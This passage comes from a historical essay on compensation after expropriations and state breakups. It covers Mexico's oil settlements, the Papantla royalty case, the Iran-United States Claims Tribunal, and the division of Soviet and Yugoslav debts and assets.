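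For Standard, the paper starts from the price Standard paid in 1932 for a larger group that included Mexican Petroleum, its main Mexican company. It assigns 21 per cent of that price to Mexican Petroleum, in line with its share of the group's market value, and adds the cost of shares Standard bought later. The total is $19.2 million in 1938 dollars, compared with compensation worth $19.4 million. Mexican Eagle's shares were worth $12.2 million in 1936, and the paper values its compensation at $43.6 million.

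Market prices are a sensible place to start, because both the companies and the government had strong reasons to exaggerate. Other evidence also suggests that Standard's fields were worth little. Mexican Petroleum paid no dividends after 1932, and production from the American companies' fields kept falling under state ownership.

But the calculation for Standard appears to contain a mistake. Discounting the payments listed in the paper at 3.2 per cent gives about $24.8 million for all the American companies except Sinclair, before any adjustment for inflation. The paper's figure after inflation is $25.3 million, which is too high, since American prices rose by more than half between 1938 and 1947. With both adjustments, the total would be nearer $20 million and Standard's share about $15 million, roughly a fifth less than the market value. Making both adjustments may reduce the value too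 much, because interest rates normally include some allowance for expected inflation, but the paper applies both to Mexican Eagle. Without the inflation adjustment, Standard roughly broke even, so neither version supports the claim that it was overpaid.

The choice of dates is also a problem, because Standard bought Mexican Petroleum in the depths of the Depression, when oil was cheap and Congress was debating a tariff on imports. But the paper plausibly argues that the company kept losing money and is unlikely to have gained value by 1938.

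The more serious difficulty is that share prices reflect political risk. If investors expect a government to seize a company, its shares fall, and a government that then pays the market price pays less because of the fear it created. The paper answers that the companies kept exploring and that oil shares also fell in other countries. This is a good answer for the exhausted fields but a weaker one for Mexican Eagle, which had Poza Rica. In 1936 its market value was only about three times its reported annual profit, and about equal to the profit the government thought it had really made. Investors must have expected those profits to end soon, or to go to the parent company rather than to them. Either way, $12.2 million probably understates the value of what Mexico took.

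Even so, Mexican Eagle's compensation was worth about 2.6 times the book value of its assets after adjusting for inflation. The figure of "almost five times" in the paper's text is not adjusted for inflation.

Mexico won the dispute over control, since it kept the industry and never formally agreed to pay for the subsoil. On the best available figures, though, it paid Standard about what Standard had paid for its fields, and paid Mexican Eagle well above the company's stock market value. The immediate benefits were small. Real labour costs per oil worker were slightly lower in 1946 than in 1937, and in the first eight years the government's real revenue from oil, apart from taxes on gasoline and imports, exceeded its level before the expropriation only in 1941.

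### The royalty holders' case

The settlements paid the companies for their property but did not deal with the royalties the companies owed to others. These royalties resemble some AI sharing pledges, in that a firm promises others part of what it will produce. One royalty holder, the Papantla Royalties Corporation, a Delaware company, had royalty and participating interests in oil from confirmatory concessions. After Papantla dissolved, its receiver, James D'Angelo, sued Petróleos Mexicanos (Pemex), the state company that had taken over the fields.

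D'Angelo argued that Papantla's share had survived. The decree listed the property of seventeen companies. Papantla was not one of them, and its royalties did not belong to any of them. On this argument, Mexico had never taken the royalties, and Pemex owed Papantla its share of all the oil produced since 1938. D'Angelo argued in the alternative that Mexico owed compensation if the royalties had ended.

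Pemex first asked for judgment without a trial in 1975 and lost, because it had no official Mexican statement of the decree's scope. It then obtained one from Mexico's attorney general, who concluded that the decree had ended the royalties as a direct consequence of taking the companies' property. In the attorney general's view, the companies could no longer use their concessions, so it was legally impossible for them to meet their obligations to royalty holders. Mexico's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1960. The court accepted that the decree had not expropriated the companies' obligations to third parties, but held that the loss of the concessions had extinguished them.

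The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated the opinion of Mexico's attorney general as conclusive. It relied on *United States v. Pink*, a 1942 case about a Russian insurer's assets in New York. In that case the Supreme Court had accepted an official Soviet statement about a 1918 decree, although the statement was issued nearly twenty years after the decree. Once the district court had accepted Mexico's reading of its own decree, the act of state doctrine barred further inquiry into it.

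D'Angelo replied that Pemex was a business, and that in a recent Cuban case four Supreme Court justices had refused to apply the doctrine to a state's purely commercial debts. The court answered that Pemex did not exist when Mexico seized the oilfields, and that expropriation is a classic act of government. D'Angelo also argued that the Bucareli talks had produced an agreement, equivalent to a treaty, that protected rights from before 1917. The court found no agreement of any kind on those rights. The Mexican commissioners had only described their government's policy at the time, which that government or a later one could change.

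The claim for compensation failed for a similar reason. Presidential decrees of 1945 and 1947 set up a process for paying people who had lost rents and royalties. Papantla's representative filed 576 claims, and the Mexican commissions paid seven. They rejected the rest with no written record of their reasons and no written notice to Papantla. The court held that these decisions were also acts of state, so it could not review them or correct any errors.

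The court held that the Mexican government could settle what its decree meant, even 38 years later and in a case against its own oil company. It did not decide for itself whether the attorney general had read the decree correctly, or hold that royalties always end when a state nationalizes the firm that owes them. A decree that transferred the concessions to Pemex with the royalties attached would have had a different effect. The court told D'Angelo to seek any remedy in Mexico, and added that the possible lack of one there did not entitle the court to hear the case.

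## Iran's revolution and the claims tribunal at The Hague

American companies that lost property in Iran's revolution could take their claims to an international tribunal, which had a fund of Iranian money to pay its awards. Papantla had no such tribunal or fund in Mexico. Iran's new rulers nationalized whole industries and cancelled oil contracts, yet they repaid the American banks and accepted a process that awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. They agreed to this in January 1981, when the United States controlled about $12 billion of Iran's assets and Iran held 52 American hostages.

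### Nationalization and the oil contracts

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi's government granted oil concessions, borrowed heavily from American banks and hired American contractors. By 1978 it was earning more than $20 billion a year from oil exports. The shah fled in January 1979, and the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini soon returned and took power. In June the new government began to nationalize banking, metals, shipbuilding, and the car and aircraft industries, according to a history of the crisis by the U.S. Department of Justice. It wanted to redistribute wealth and end Iran's dependence on foreign capital. On 25 June it also nationalized every insurance company, including one partly owned by the American insurer AIG.

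The revolutionary government then turned to the oil contracts. Iran had first nationalized its oil in 1951, but the shah's government later let foreign companies back in through joint ventures. On 8 January 1980 the Revolutionary Council passed the Single Article Act, which let a commission appointed by the oil minister annul any oil agreement it considered contrary to the 1951 law. The same commission would settle any resulting claims, including companies' claims for compensation.

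The American oil company Amoco lost two ventures in this way. According to a 1982 filing at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a letter of 11 August 1980 ended Amoco's 1958 offshore oil agreement, for which one of its subsidiaries claimed $1.457 billion. On 24 December 1980, Amoco learned by telex that its gas-processing contract was "null and void".

Iran was more cautious about its debts, which it threatened to repudiate but apparently never did. Robert Carswell, deputy secretary of the US Treasury during the crisis, recalls in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience* (1982) that Iranian officials talked of refusing to honour the "Shah's debts". But Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* reported that Iran had never repudiated the bank loans and kept up repayments until the United States froze its money.

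### The freeze of November 1979

On 4 November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, amid reports that Iran was about to withdraw its deposits from American banks, President Jimmy Carter froze all Iranian government assets under US control. The White House's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) stated that the freeze was meant to ensure that Iran met American claims in an orderly way. Carter's report to Congress the same day also listed the release of the hostages as a purpose. The next day Iran's acting foreign minister, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, responded by announcing that Iran had nationalized all American assets in the country.

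The Treasury first estimated that the order covered $8 billion, but a census eight months later found more than $11 billion, and interest eventually raised the total above $12 billion. About $5.6 billion was in the overseas branches of ten American banks, mostly in London. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York held another $2.4 billion in gold, cash and securities. Banks and businesses inside the United States held most of the rest, about a third of the total.

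The overseas deposits were the most valuable of the frozen assets for bargaining, but the freeze on them was the most legally doubtful. Washington argued that American banks had to obey American law wherever they operated, and that it could block dollar accounts abroad because dollar payments pass through New York. If Iran paid a German exporter from a dollar account in London, for example, the London bank's correspondent in New York would pay the New York correspondent of the exporter's bank.

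Iran sued in Britain, France, West Germany and Turkey to recover the deposits. Carswell reports that some experts thought Iran might eventually have won, but the suits would have taken years, and no allied government wanted to help Iran while it held diplomats hostage. Meanwhile the Carter administration let American banks declare Iran in default and repay themselves from the Iranian deposits they held abroad. The banks quickly took more than $2 billion.

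### How the Algiers Accords divided the money

By late 1980 Iran badly needed the money. Iraq had invaded in September, and Iran's oil export income had fallen to almost nothing. ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), based on an American diplomat's recollections, reports that around Christmas Iran's negotiators still demanded a $24 billion deposit to cover the frozen assets and the wealth the shah had allegedly stolen. The two sides negotiated only through Algeria, which carried their messages. President-elect Ronald Reagan had made clear that the talks would end when he took office on 20 January. On 15 January Iran dropped its demand for more cash and offered to pay off its syndicated loans, which groups of banks had made jointly.

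The settlement of 19 January took the form of declarations by Algeria that both governments accepted. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) required the United States to move Iranian assets to an escrow account at the Bank of England. Once the account held $7.955 billion, Iran had to free the hostages. Algeria would then divide the money as follows:

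| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off the syndicated loans, with interest to the end of 1980 | $3.667 billion | 46 per cent |
| Reserve for other debts to American banks and disputed interest | $1.418 billion | 18 per cent |
| Immediate transfer to Iran | $2.870 billion | 36 per cent |

Iran affirmed in the text that it intended to pay all its debts, including those the shah's government had incurred. The first payment also covered the foreign banks in the syndicates, according to a presidential report in the Reagan Library. These banks benefited from the freeze because they had lent alongside American banks. Iran would get back any of the $1.418 billion left after it had settled with the remaining bank creditors.

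Companies with claims over factories, oilfields and unfinished construction work had to wait for arbitration. To make sure there would be money for them, the accords set up a security account, funded by Iranian deposits in banks inside the United States. Half of each transfer went to Iran and half into the account until it held $1 billion. Until Iran had satisfied every award against it, it had to top up the account to at least $500 million whenever the balance fell below that amount.

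In return, the United States agreed to end all American lawsuits against Iran and cancel the court orders that tied up its assets. It also promised to tell American courts that neither sovereign immunity nor the act of state doctrine should bar Iran's claims to the shah's wealth. That promise did little to help Iran, which had sued the shah and his wife in New York for $56 billion. The state's highest court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 1984 because the case had too little connection with New York.

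### The tribunal and its standard of compensation

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal began work on 1 July 1981. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. Panels of one Iranian appointee, one American appointee and one of the jointly chosen members can decide individual claims. The tribunal could hear Americans' claims against Iran, and Iranians' claims against the United States, over debts, contracts and expropriated property. Claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file, and governments presented claims of less than $250,000 for their citizens. Awards are final, and the winner can enforce an award against either government in the courts of any country.

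Amoco's gas-processing claim shows how the tribunal approached compensation. Amoco owned half of Khemco, a venture that extracted sulphur and liquid fuels from natural gas, and wanted to recover the profits that Khemco would have made. It projected a net cash flow of $565 million in 1979 dollars and discounted this at 6.5 per cent a year to allow for delay and risk. It valued the company at $360 million and its own share at $183 million.

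Iran offered about $14.7 million, which was half of the net book value and less than a twelfth of Amoco's figure. It pointed out that Amoco had invested only $6 million and had already earned over $41 million. Iran also argued that Amoco could invest the compensation and so profit twice. That argument was weak, because discounting the future profits already accounted for the return on money received early. But Amoco's discount rate seems low for a business in a country that had just been through a revolution.

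In *Amoco Int'l Finance Corp. v. Iran* (1987), the judges of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected both methods. They relied on the Treaty of Amity, which the United States had signed with the shah's government in 1955. The treaty still bound the revolutionary government that had overthrown the shah. It allowed each country to take the other's property only for a public purpose and with "the prompt payment of just compensation", defined as the full equivalent of what it took. That is close to the formula Cordell Hull had pressed on Mexico. The tribunal noted that customary law on the amount of compensation was still unsettled, so the treaty gave American companies a firmer claim than custom would have.

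The tribunal held that full value meant Khemco's value as a going concern. This included its plant, finances, contracts, goodwill and commercial prospects, but not the profits it might have made after Iran took it over. The distinction is hard to apply, since a buyer pays for goodwill and prospects only because of the profits they are likely to bring. Neither party had supplied the figures for such a valuation, so the tribunal ordered both sides to submit more evidence and left the amount for a later award.

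Many claimants still had to bargain after winning. Phillips Petroleum sought $152.9 million plus interest for its one-sixth share of two offshore oilfields. In June 1989 the tribunal awarded it $110 million, but Iran asked the full tribunal to revoke the award and was also pursuing a counterclaim for oil Phillips had received. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award on Agreed Terms* (1990) recorded the two sides' settlement in January 1990. Phillips received $92 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *International Briefs* (1990), and the US Treasury deducted a fee of $1 million. The $92 million was about 60 per cent of the original claim before interest, and it came more than eight years after Phillips filed the claim.

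### What each side received, and the cases still open in 2026

Americans filed about 4,700 private claims against Iran, which led to awards of more than $2.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of State. The first $1 billion in the security account could not have covered all those awards, so the refill rule protected claimants.

Iran's main recoveries have come from the US government. The shah's government had paid into an American trust fund for weapons purchases, and Carter froze the remaining money in 1979. Brookings' *The Terror Financing Risks of America's $400 Million Cash Payment to Iran* describes a claim Iran filed in 1982 that covered 1,126 contracts. The United States settled the dispute over the fund for $1.7 billion in January 2016, according to Mealey's *Government Reaches $1.7B Hague Claims Tribunal Settlement With Iran*. The payment returned Iran's own money with compensation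 for the delay, so it is not really comparable to an award for an expropriated oilfield.

In March 2020 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled on non-military property that the United States had failed to return after 1981. The United States later paid $43 million under the ruling, according to an Iranian news agency report in Hiyaw's *US Deposits $43 Million Compensation in Iran's Account*.

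The tribunal has resolved all the private claims, leaving only disputes between the two governments. Most concern contracts for goods and services, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, and others concern whether the governments have kept the accords. Iran has multibillion-dollar claims dating from 1981, and the tribunal heard arguments in the largest of these in 2019, as Boies Schiller Flexner's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (2026) notes.

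Iran has also reportedly filed a new case over American military operations since early 2025. It relies on the first paragraph of the accords, in which the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. In a case Iran brought in 1996 over sanctions and alleged covert operations, Washington argued that this paragraph was a political statement that created no legal obligation. The tribunal still has not decided that case, so a ruling on the new one is probably years away.

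Charles Brower, a former American member of the tribunal, suggested in 2023 that the governments settle all the contract cases at once. They got a chance to talk on 17 June 2026, when they signed a memorandum that formally ended military operations and allowed sixty days to negotiate a final deal (Naaman, *Reparations by Another Name*, 2026).

### How much depended on the assets and the hostages

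Iran could pay its American creditors and still gain from settling, because $12 billion of its assets were frozen, while the loan repayments, the reserve for the banks and the $2.5 billion in later awards add up to about $7.6 billion. Cuba had no such incentive, because it had seized American property worth at least ten times the Cuban assets that the United States blocked. Carswell noted in 1982 that Cuba had paid nothing and that China had settled after thirty years for 40 cents on the dollar. Russia's creditors had also held far too few Russian assets to make payment worthwhile for the Bolsheviks.

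The frozen assets probably did less to get the bank loans repaid than these comparisons suggest. If Iran was still making payments when the freeze began, it might have continued without the freeze, because it needed foreign banks for its oil trade. But Carswell, who helped run the freeze, doubted the loans would be repaid, and the "Shah's debts" remarks gave him some reason to. The argument that the assets provided leverage is stronger for the expropriated companies, whose alternative was to take their claims to the commission that had annulled their contracts.

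The hostage crisis indirectly helped these companies. Carswell thinks that if Iran had released the hostages within a few months, Carter might have unfrozen the money and left the claimants to pursue Iran on their own. The long stalemate gave them time to tie up Iranian assets in American courts and lobby for protection. It also kept allied governments from helping Iran recover its deposits. In explaining the timing of the deal, the U.S. Institute of Peace also emphasizes the war with Iraq, for which Iran urgently had to rebuild its armed forces.

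Such leverage is hard to use twice. In 1979 the international bank claims of members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, grew by $40 billion, of which $16.5 billion was placed with American banks. In 1980 their claims grew by $44 billion, but American banks got only $1.1 billion of that. Carswell thought fear of another freeze might be one of several reasons for the drop. He also observed that the Soviet Union had for years taken care to owe American banks and companies more than it held in assets the American government could freeze.

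The accords did much less for people whose claims Washington was willing to give up. They barred the hostages from suing Iran over their captivity and excluded claims for injuries and damage caused by revolutionary crowds acting independently of the government. The former hostages repeatedly challenged the bar in American courts and lost. By 2015 they were asking Congress for compensation instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostages* (2015). The tribunal also could not hear claims under contracts that required disputes to go only to Iranian courts.

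A claimant's nationality could matter as much as the merits of the claim. A filing at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal shows that Phillips had two foreign partners in its offshore contract, the Italian company AGIP and India's Oil and Natural Gas Commission. Neither could use the tribunal or draw on the security account. Iranian owners of nationalized firms could not either, unless they were also American citizens, because the tribunal did not hear Iranians' claims against their own government.

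## Dividing the debts and assets of the Soviet Union

In the autumn of 1991, the Soviet Union was about to split into fifteen states, and its creditors had to ask which of them would owe the debt. Iran's creditors had not faced this question, because the revolution left the state of Iran intact. The Soviet republics first promised to be responsible for each other's payments, then divided the debt into percentage shares. Within about a year, most of them had agreed in principle to let Russia take on all of the debt, together with everything the Soviet Union owned abroad. Russia made the last payment in 2017.

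### The memorandum of October 1991

The Soviet Union borrowed heavily in its last years to import food, consumer goods and machinery. *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club*, which Sergey Storchak wrote as Russia's deputy finance minister, puts the foreign debt at $31 billion in 1985 and almost $97 billion in 1991. Nearly a third of it was short-term, and Paris Club governments held about half. Estimates at the time ranged from $65 billion to $100 billion.

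*After the Fall*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's official history, reports that creditor governments worried that some republics would repudiate their share of the Soviet debt. The Russian government suggested making every republic responsible for the whole debt. Finance officials from the Group of Seven (G7), the leading industrial countries, readily agreed, and a memorandum of 28 October 1991 made the republics "jointly and severally" liable. In theory, creditors could have demanded the whole $97 billion from Kyrgyzstan, whose own share was later put at $0.9 billion. The chapter notes that this meant little in practice, since no small republic could have paid Russia's or Ukraine's share. The main use of joint liability to the creditors was probably to stop any republic from leaving the union free of debt.

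Storchak writes that twelve republics, all except the Baltic states, gave this undertaking. But when the G7 offered on 21 November to defer $3.6 billion of payments, only eight signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Union Granted Billions in Debt Relief* (1991). Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Uzbekistan objected to joint responsibility or thought they would pay too much. Yegor Gaidar, a Russian deputy premier, said the G7 had threatened to stop all credits, including those for food. The talks nearly failed before Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan offered to repay the whole debt themselves.

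### The shares of December 1991

On 4 December the republics agreed on a treaty that gave each a fixed percentage of both the debts and assets. An earlier Ukrainian proposal, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991), would have based the shares on each republic's population, foreign trade and output. The table applies the percentages to the debt and to the loans the Soviet Union had made to other countries, which had a nominal value of about $150 billion.

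| Republic | Share | Debt owed | Loans to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 61.34% | $59.2 billion | $92.0 billion |
| Ukraine | 16.37% | $15.8 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Belarus | 4.13% | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Kazakhstan | 3.86% | $3.7 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Uzbekistan | 3.27% | $3.2 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Seven other republics | 7.88% | $7.6 billion | $11.8 billion |
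| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 3.17% | $3.1 billion | $4.8 billion |

The Baltic states refused their shares. They held that the Soviet Union had annexed them illegally in 1940, so they were regaining their independence and were not its successors. Uzbekistan, a large gold producer, also refused at first, although the G7 had made aid to each republic conditional on signing. On the same day, the Soviet foreign trade bank, Vneshekonombank, announced it would stop repaying principal on many of its loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Suspends Its Repayment of Loans* (1991).

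### Why the shares gave way to the zero option

In 1992 only Russia could even try to pay, and it paid about 10 per cent of what was due. The other republics' economies were collapsing. Uvarov, in *The heavy legacy of the Soviet regime*, adds that these republics made little effort to pay but kept their claims to the assets. A Ukrainian deputy minister, however, said Ukraine would pay $2.5 billion in 1992, according to American Banker's *Ukraine set to repay share of Soviet debt*.

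Joint liability also weakened each republic's incentive to pay, because a republic that paid its own share in full would still have been liable for its neighbours' shares. The creditors wanted to deal with one debtor.

Under the "zero option", Russia would take on another republic's share of the Soviet debt in exchange for that republic's share of Soviet assets abroad, including loans, gold and embassies. In July 1992 the former republics still planned to divide the assets, and signed an *Agreement on the division of all property of the former USSR abroad*, which the United Nations published in 2011. On 9 October the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that had replaced the union, adopted the zero option at a summit in Bishkek.

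Storchak writes that Russia had signed zero-option agreements with twelve republics by March 1993. But according to a memorandum from that April in the World Bank's *Paris Club* (1993) file, only Belarus, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had given up their claims to the assets, and the Uzbek agreement still needed clarification. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Tajikistan had agreed only that Russia would manage their debts, and Azerbaijan and Georgia had signed nothing. The memorandum is probably more reliable, because a World Bank official wrote it within days of the talks, while Storchak wrote more than a decade later.

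Belarus, for example, gave up a $6.2 billion share of the loans to escape a $4.0 billion share of the debt, a loss of $2.2 billion on paper. But if the loans were worth only 10 cents on the dollar, it gave up about $0.6 billion. Each republic's percentage share was the same for debts and loans, so the exchange was worth accepting for any of them if the loans were worth less than about 64 cents on the dollar.

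This calculation leaves out gold, diamonds and buildings. The gold would not have changed the result, since the Soviet reserve was worth perhaps $2.7 billion in November 1991 and Belarus's share would have been about $0.1 billion. The calculation also assumes that Belarus would have had to repay its debt in full, which was never likely.

The loans were worth very little. Borrowers should have paid Russia about $10 billion in 1992 but paid $120 million, some of it in goods. A dozen political allies, including Cuba, Iraq, Syria and Vietnam, owed nearly half the nominal total, and many of them had used the credit to buy weapons. Cuba told Russia it did not want to discuss its debt "ever", according to The Independent's *Russia's dollars 142bn loans to Third World may be lost*.

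Storchak concludes that the assets were worth only a tenth of the debts Russia took on. He bases this on seventeen very poor countries, whose debts to Russia fell from $15.5 billion to $1.6 billion after Paris Club treatment. These countries were not typical borrowers, and Storchak wanted to rebut the charge that Russia had profited from the exchange. Still, the tiny payments of 1992 suggest that his estimate was roughly right.

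### Ukraine's unratified agreement

Ukraine insisted that it was an heir to both the assets and the debts of the Soviet Union. This held up Russia's talks with the Paris Club until March 1993, when the creditors agreed not to ask Ukraine for payments covered by a Russian rescheduling while Russia and Ukraine were still negotiating.

Ukraine signed a zero-option agreement in December 1994. Its prime minister, Vitaly Masol, explained that Ukraine did not have the $800 million a year needed to service its share of the debt, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal*. But the agreement needed parliament's approval, and in February 1997 parliament postponed ratification until Russia provided a full inventory of Soviet property abroad, with valuations, and figures for the gold reserve and the diamond fund. The requests were reasonable, since Ukraine could not judge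 the exchange without knowing what it was giving up. Russia refused to provide the information, and parliament never ratified the agreement.

Ukraine had little success in foreign courts. In 2002 an English court recognized Russia's ownership of the former Soviet trade mission in London, but barred Russia from disposing of the building until the two countries had settled their dispute. Denmark's Supreme Court rejected Ukraine's claims outright in 2007, because the Danish government had recognized Russia's right to Soviet property.

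President Vladimir Putin said in 2020 that Russia had paid $16 billion on Ukraine's behalf. Uvarov argues that the payment did not oblige Ukraine to give up its claims, because the 1994 agreement never came into force. That seems right, but Ukraine had accepted 16.37 per cent of the debt in 1991 and left Russia to pay it, so a fair settlement would presumably deduct that share from any Ukrainian claim.

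### Russia as the continuator state

Russia wanted to be the Soviet Union's continuator mainly to get the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, with its veto. A new state would have had to apply for UN membership and would have had no claim to a permanent seat. Russia took over the seat in December 1991 with the support of the other CIS members.

Other governments also had reasons to accept this. They wanted a government to take responsibility for the Soviet Union's arms control treaties, and the law gave them little guidance. *Treaty Succession and Related Issues* (1992), a speech from the US State Department's legal office, described the law as unsettled and almost non-existent. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed all Soviet obligations on arms limitation and disarmament, as *Arms Control Agreements* (1993) records.

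Strategic nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995). Russia's status as the Soviet Union's continuator did not by itself give it control of them. On 30 December 1991 the CIS leaders agreed that Russia's president could decide to use the weapons only with the consent of the leaders of the other three states. In early 1993 the dispute over Soviet property was also endangering START I, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia-Ukraine Tensions Threaten START I*. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all later gave up their weapons.

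Russia took on the whole Soviet debt, more than a continuator state has to accept. Under the equitable proportion rule, the republics that left would have taken a share.

### From rescheduling to the last payment

On 2 April 1993 Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Shokhin, signed a declaration in Paris reaffirming Russia's liability for the Soviet debt. He also asked the creditors to release from joint liability every republic that had accepted the zero option. The creditors' consent mattered because a deal among debtors does not remove a creditor's right to pursue each of them.

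The Paris Club gave Russia more than $15 billion of relief for 1993, mostly by postponing payments. Russia had told its creditors that it could pay them at most $3.5 billion in total that year, so taking responsibility for the whole debt cost it little cash at first. Two more one-year deals followed. In April 1996, after five days of talks, the Club rescheduled $33 billion of debt, giving Russia up to 25 years to repay. Russia joined the Club as a creditor in September 1997, while it was still one of the Club's largest debtors.

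In August 1998, after a fall in oil prices and several years of budget deficits, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payments on much of its domestic debt. Payments due on foreign debt in 1999 would have taken more than 80 per cent of planned federal tax revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Paris Club Debt and U.S. Interests*, the government kept paying the foreign debts Russia had incurred itself but not those it had inherited. It never denied owing the Soviet debts, so this was a default rather than a repudiation.

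The London Club, which represented the commercial banks, settled in 2000. Kharas, Pinto and Ulatov (2001), in *An Analysis of Russia's 1998 Meltdown*, report that the banks wrote off a third of the $31.8 billion they were owed and lost more than 50 per cent in present value. In return they received bonds issued by the Russian state, so Russia could no longer stop paying them without defaulting on its own bonds. It had been able to do so before because, as the Jamestown Foundation explains, the banks' old claims were on Vneshekonombank.

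The governments in the Paris Club were less generous. In January 2001 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov announced that Russia would pay only $1.6 billion of the $3.6 billion it owed them that year. The IMF indicated that it would not approve a new programme, and Germany said that full membership of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) depended on payment. Sweden, which held the European Union's presidency, linked payment to support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Standard & Poor's ruled out raising Russia's credit rating. Putin overruled Kasyanov and promised to pay in full.

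Rising oil prices then made repayment easy. Russia paid the Paris Club $15 billion early in 2005 and repaid the remaining debt of about $22 billion in August 2006, which the Paris Club (2006) called the largest prepayment it had ever received. Smaller creditors waited longer, and some accepted goods in part payment. On 8 August 2017 Russia paid off the last Soviet debt, $125.2 million owed to Bosnia and Herzegovina from Soviet trade with Yugoslavia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pays Off Last Soviet Debt* (2017).

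### Credit, status or assets

The assets are the weakest explanation for why Russia paid. Russian officials may have hoped for more in 1992, but by 1997 they expected to collect only $600 million a year on claims of about $140 billion (RFE/RL 1997). Some of the largest claims later shrank further, including those on Iraq, which owed Russia more than any other creditor in the Paris Club's debt relief deal. The embassies and gold were useful immediately but worth far less than the debts.

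Russia's need for credit explains most of what it did up to 2001. In 1991 it depended on Western governments for food credits and hoped for IMF loans, whereas the Bolsheviks in 1918 had expected no help from the countries whose investors held the bonds they cancelled. Taking on the whole Soviet debt allowed Russia to negotiate without waiting for every other republic to agree, and its creditors let it postpone most of the payments. When it ran out of money in 1998, it delayed payments on the Soviet debt but kept paying the debts in its own name, which mattered most for future borrowing.

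Russia's status is harder to separate from its credit. Russia already had its UN seat ten months before the Bishkek summit, so it did not get the seat by taking on the debt. But according to Cyprus Mail's *The Bolsheviks to Putin* (2022), Andrey Vavilov, a former deputy finance minister, wrote that the Paris Club recognized Russia as a creditor nation in return for Russia's accepting the debt. The threats of 2001 also concerned both money and G8 membership.

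By 2006 Russia was replacing foreign borrowing with domestic borrowing, so it had less need to please foreign lenders. Early repayment saved $7.7 billion in interest, according to Trend's *Russia, Paris Club ink deal on pre-term debt repayment* (2006), although Russia gave up whatever it could have earned by investing the money. Putin presented the repayment as a matter of pride, saying that Russians had lived for years "with our hand held out", according to Dawn's *Russia repays $23.7bn debt* (2006). In 2017, when Russia was under Western sanctions and paying off the last small debts, the economist Andrey Nechaev told The Moscow Times (2017) that the repayment was "in a sense" a PR campaign to show that Russia was a reliable borrower.

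## Dividing the debts and assets of Yugoslavia

After Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia and Bosnia and Herzegovina declared independence from Yugoslavia, the two remaining republics, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia on 27 April 1992. Its government claimed to be the old federation's continuator, with a right to its UN seat. Russia had succeeded with the same claim about the Soviet Union a few months earlier, but other governments rejected the new Yugoslav state's claim. The five states did not agree on how to divide the old federation's debts and assets until 2001, and some people with savings in Yugoslav banks waited much longer for their money.

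### Why Belgrade's claim failed

The other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States had supported Russia's claim, but the four other Yugoslav republics opposed Belgrade's. Belgrade argued that they had seceded illegally from a state that still existed. According to *The Agreement on Succession Issues and Some Dilemmas Regarding Its Implementation* (Škrk, Polak Petrič and Rakovec, 2015), this claim was the main reason for the long delay, apart from the violence of the break-up. Two of the three writers were Slovenian diplomats and so not neutral, but it is hard to see how anyone could have divided a state's property while one party insisted that it was that state.

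The European Community set up a peace conference in 1991, with an arbitration commission to advise it on the law. The commission's five members were the presidents of the French, German, Italian, Spanish and Belgian constitutional courts, and Robert Badinter of France chaired it. The Yugoslav presidency could have chosen two members but failed to agree on any names.

The Badinter Arbitration Commission found in late 1991 that the federation was dissolving, and on 4 July 1992 that the process was complete. In *Opinion No. 10* (1992), it called the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia "a new State which cannot be considered the sole successor". Since no predecessor survived, no state could keep the federation's property by default. The commission held in *Opinion No. 9* that the successors had to settle everything equitably and by agreement. In *Opinion No. 14* (1993), it added that land and buildings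 belonged to the state where they stood.

These opinions were not binding, but Craven (1996), in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, considers them authoritative statements of the law. He notes that the Community's members cited Opinion No. 10 when they rejected Belgrade's claim. The members ignored the commission on other questions, recognizing Croatia and withholding recognition from Macedonia against its findings. So the opinions probably gave governments a legal basis for a position most of them already wanted to take.

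In September 1992 the UN Security Council decided that the Federal Republic could not automatically continue the old Yugoslavia's UN membership. Belgrade gave up its claim to continuity only after President Slobodan Milošević fell in October 2000, when it applied to join the UN as a new state. The new government needed foreign money, which the claim had made harder to get. That December the International Monetary Fund let it succeed to a share of the old Yugoslavia's IMF membership, backdated to 14 December 1992, and approved $151 million in emergency aid (IMF 2000).

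### The two percentage keys

The five states signed the United Nations' *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001) in Vienna on 29 June 2001, and it came into force in June 2004. Separate deals with creditors had already divided much of the debt by then, and the treaty declared those deals final.

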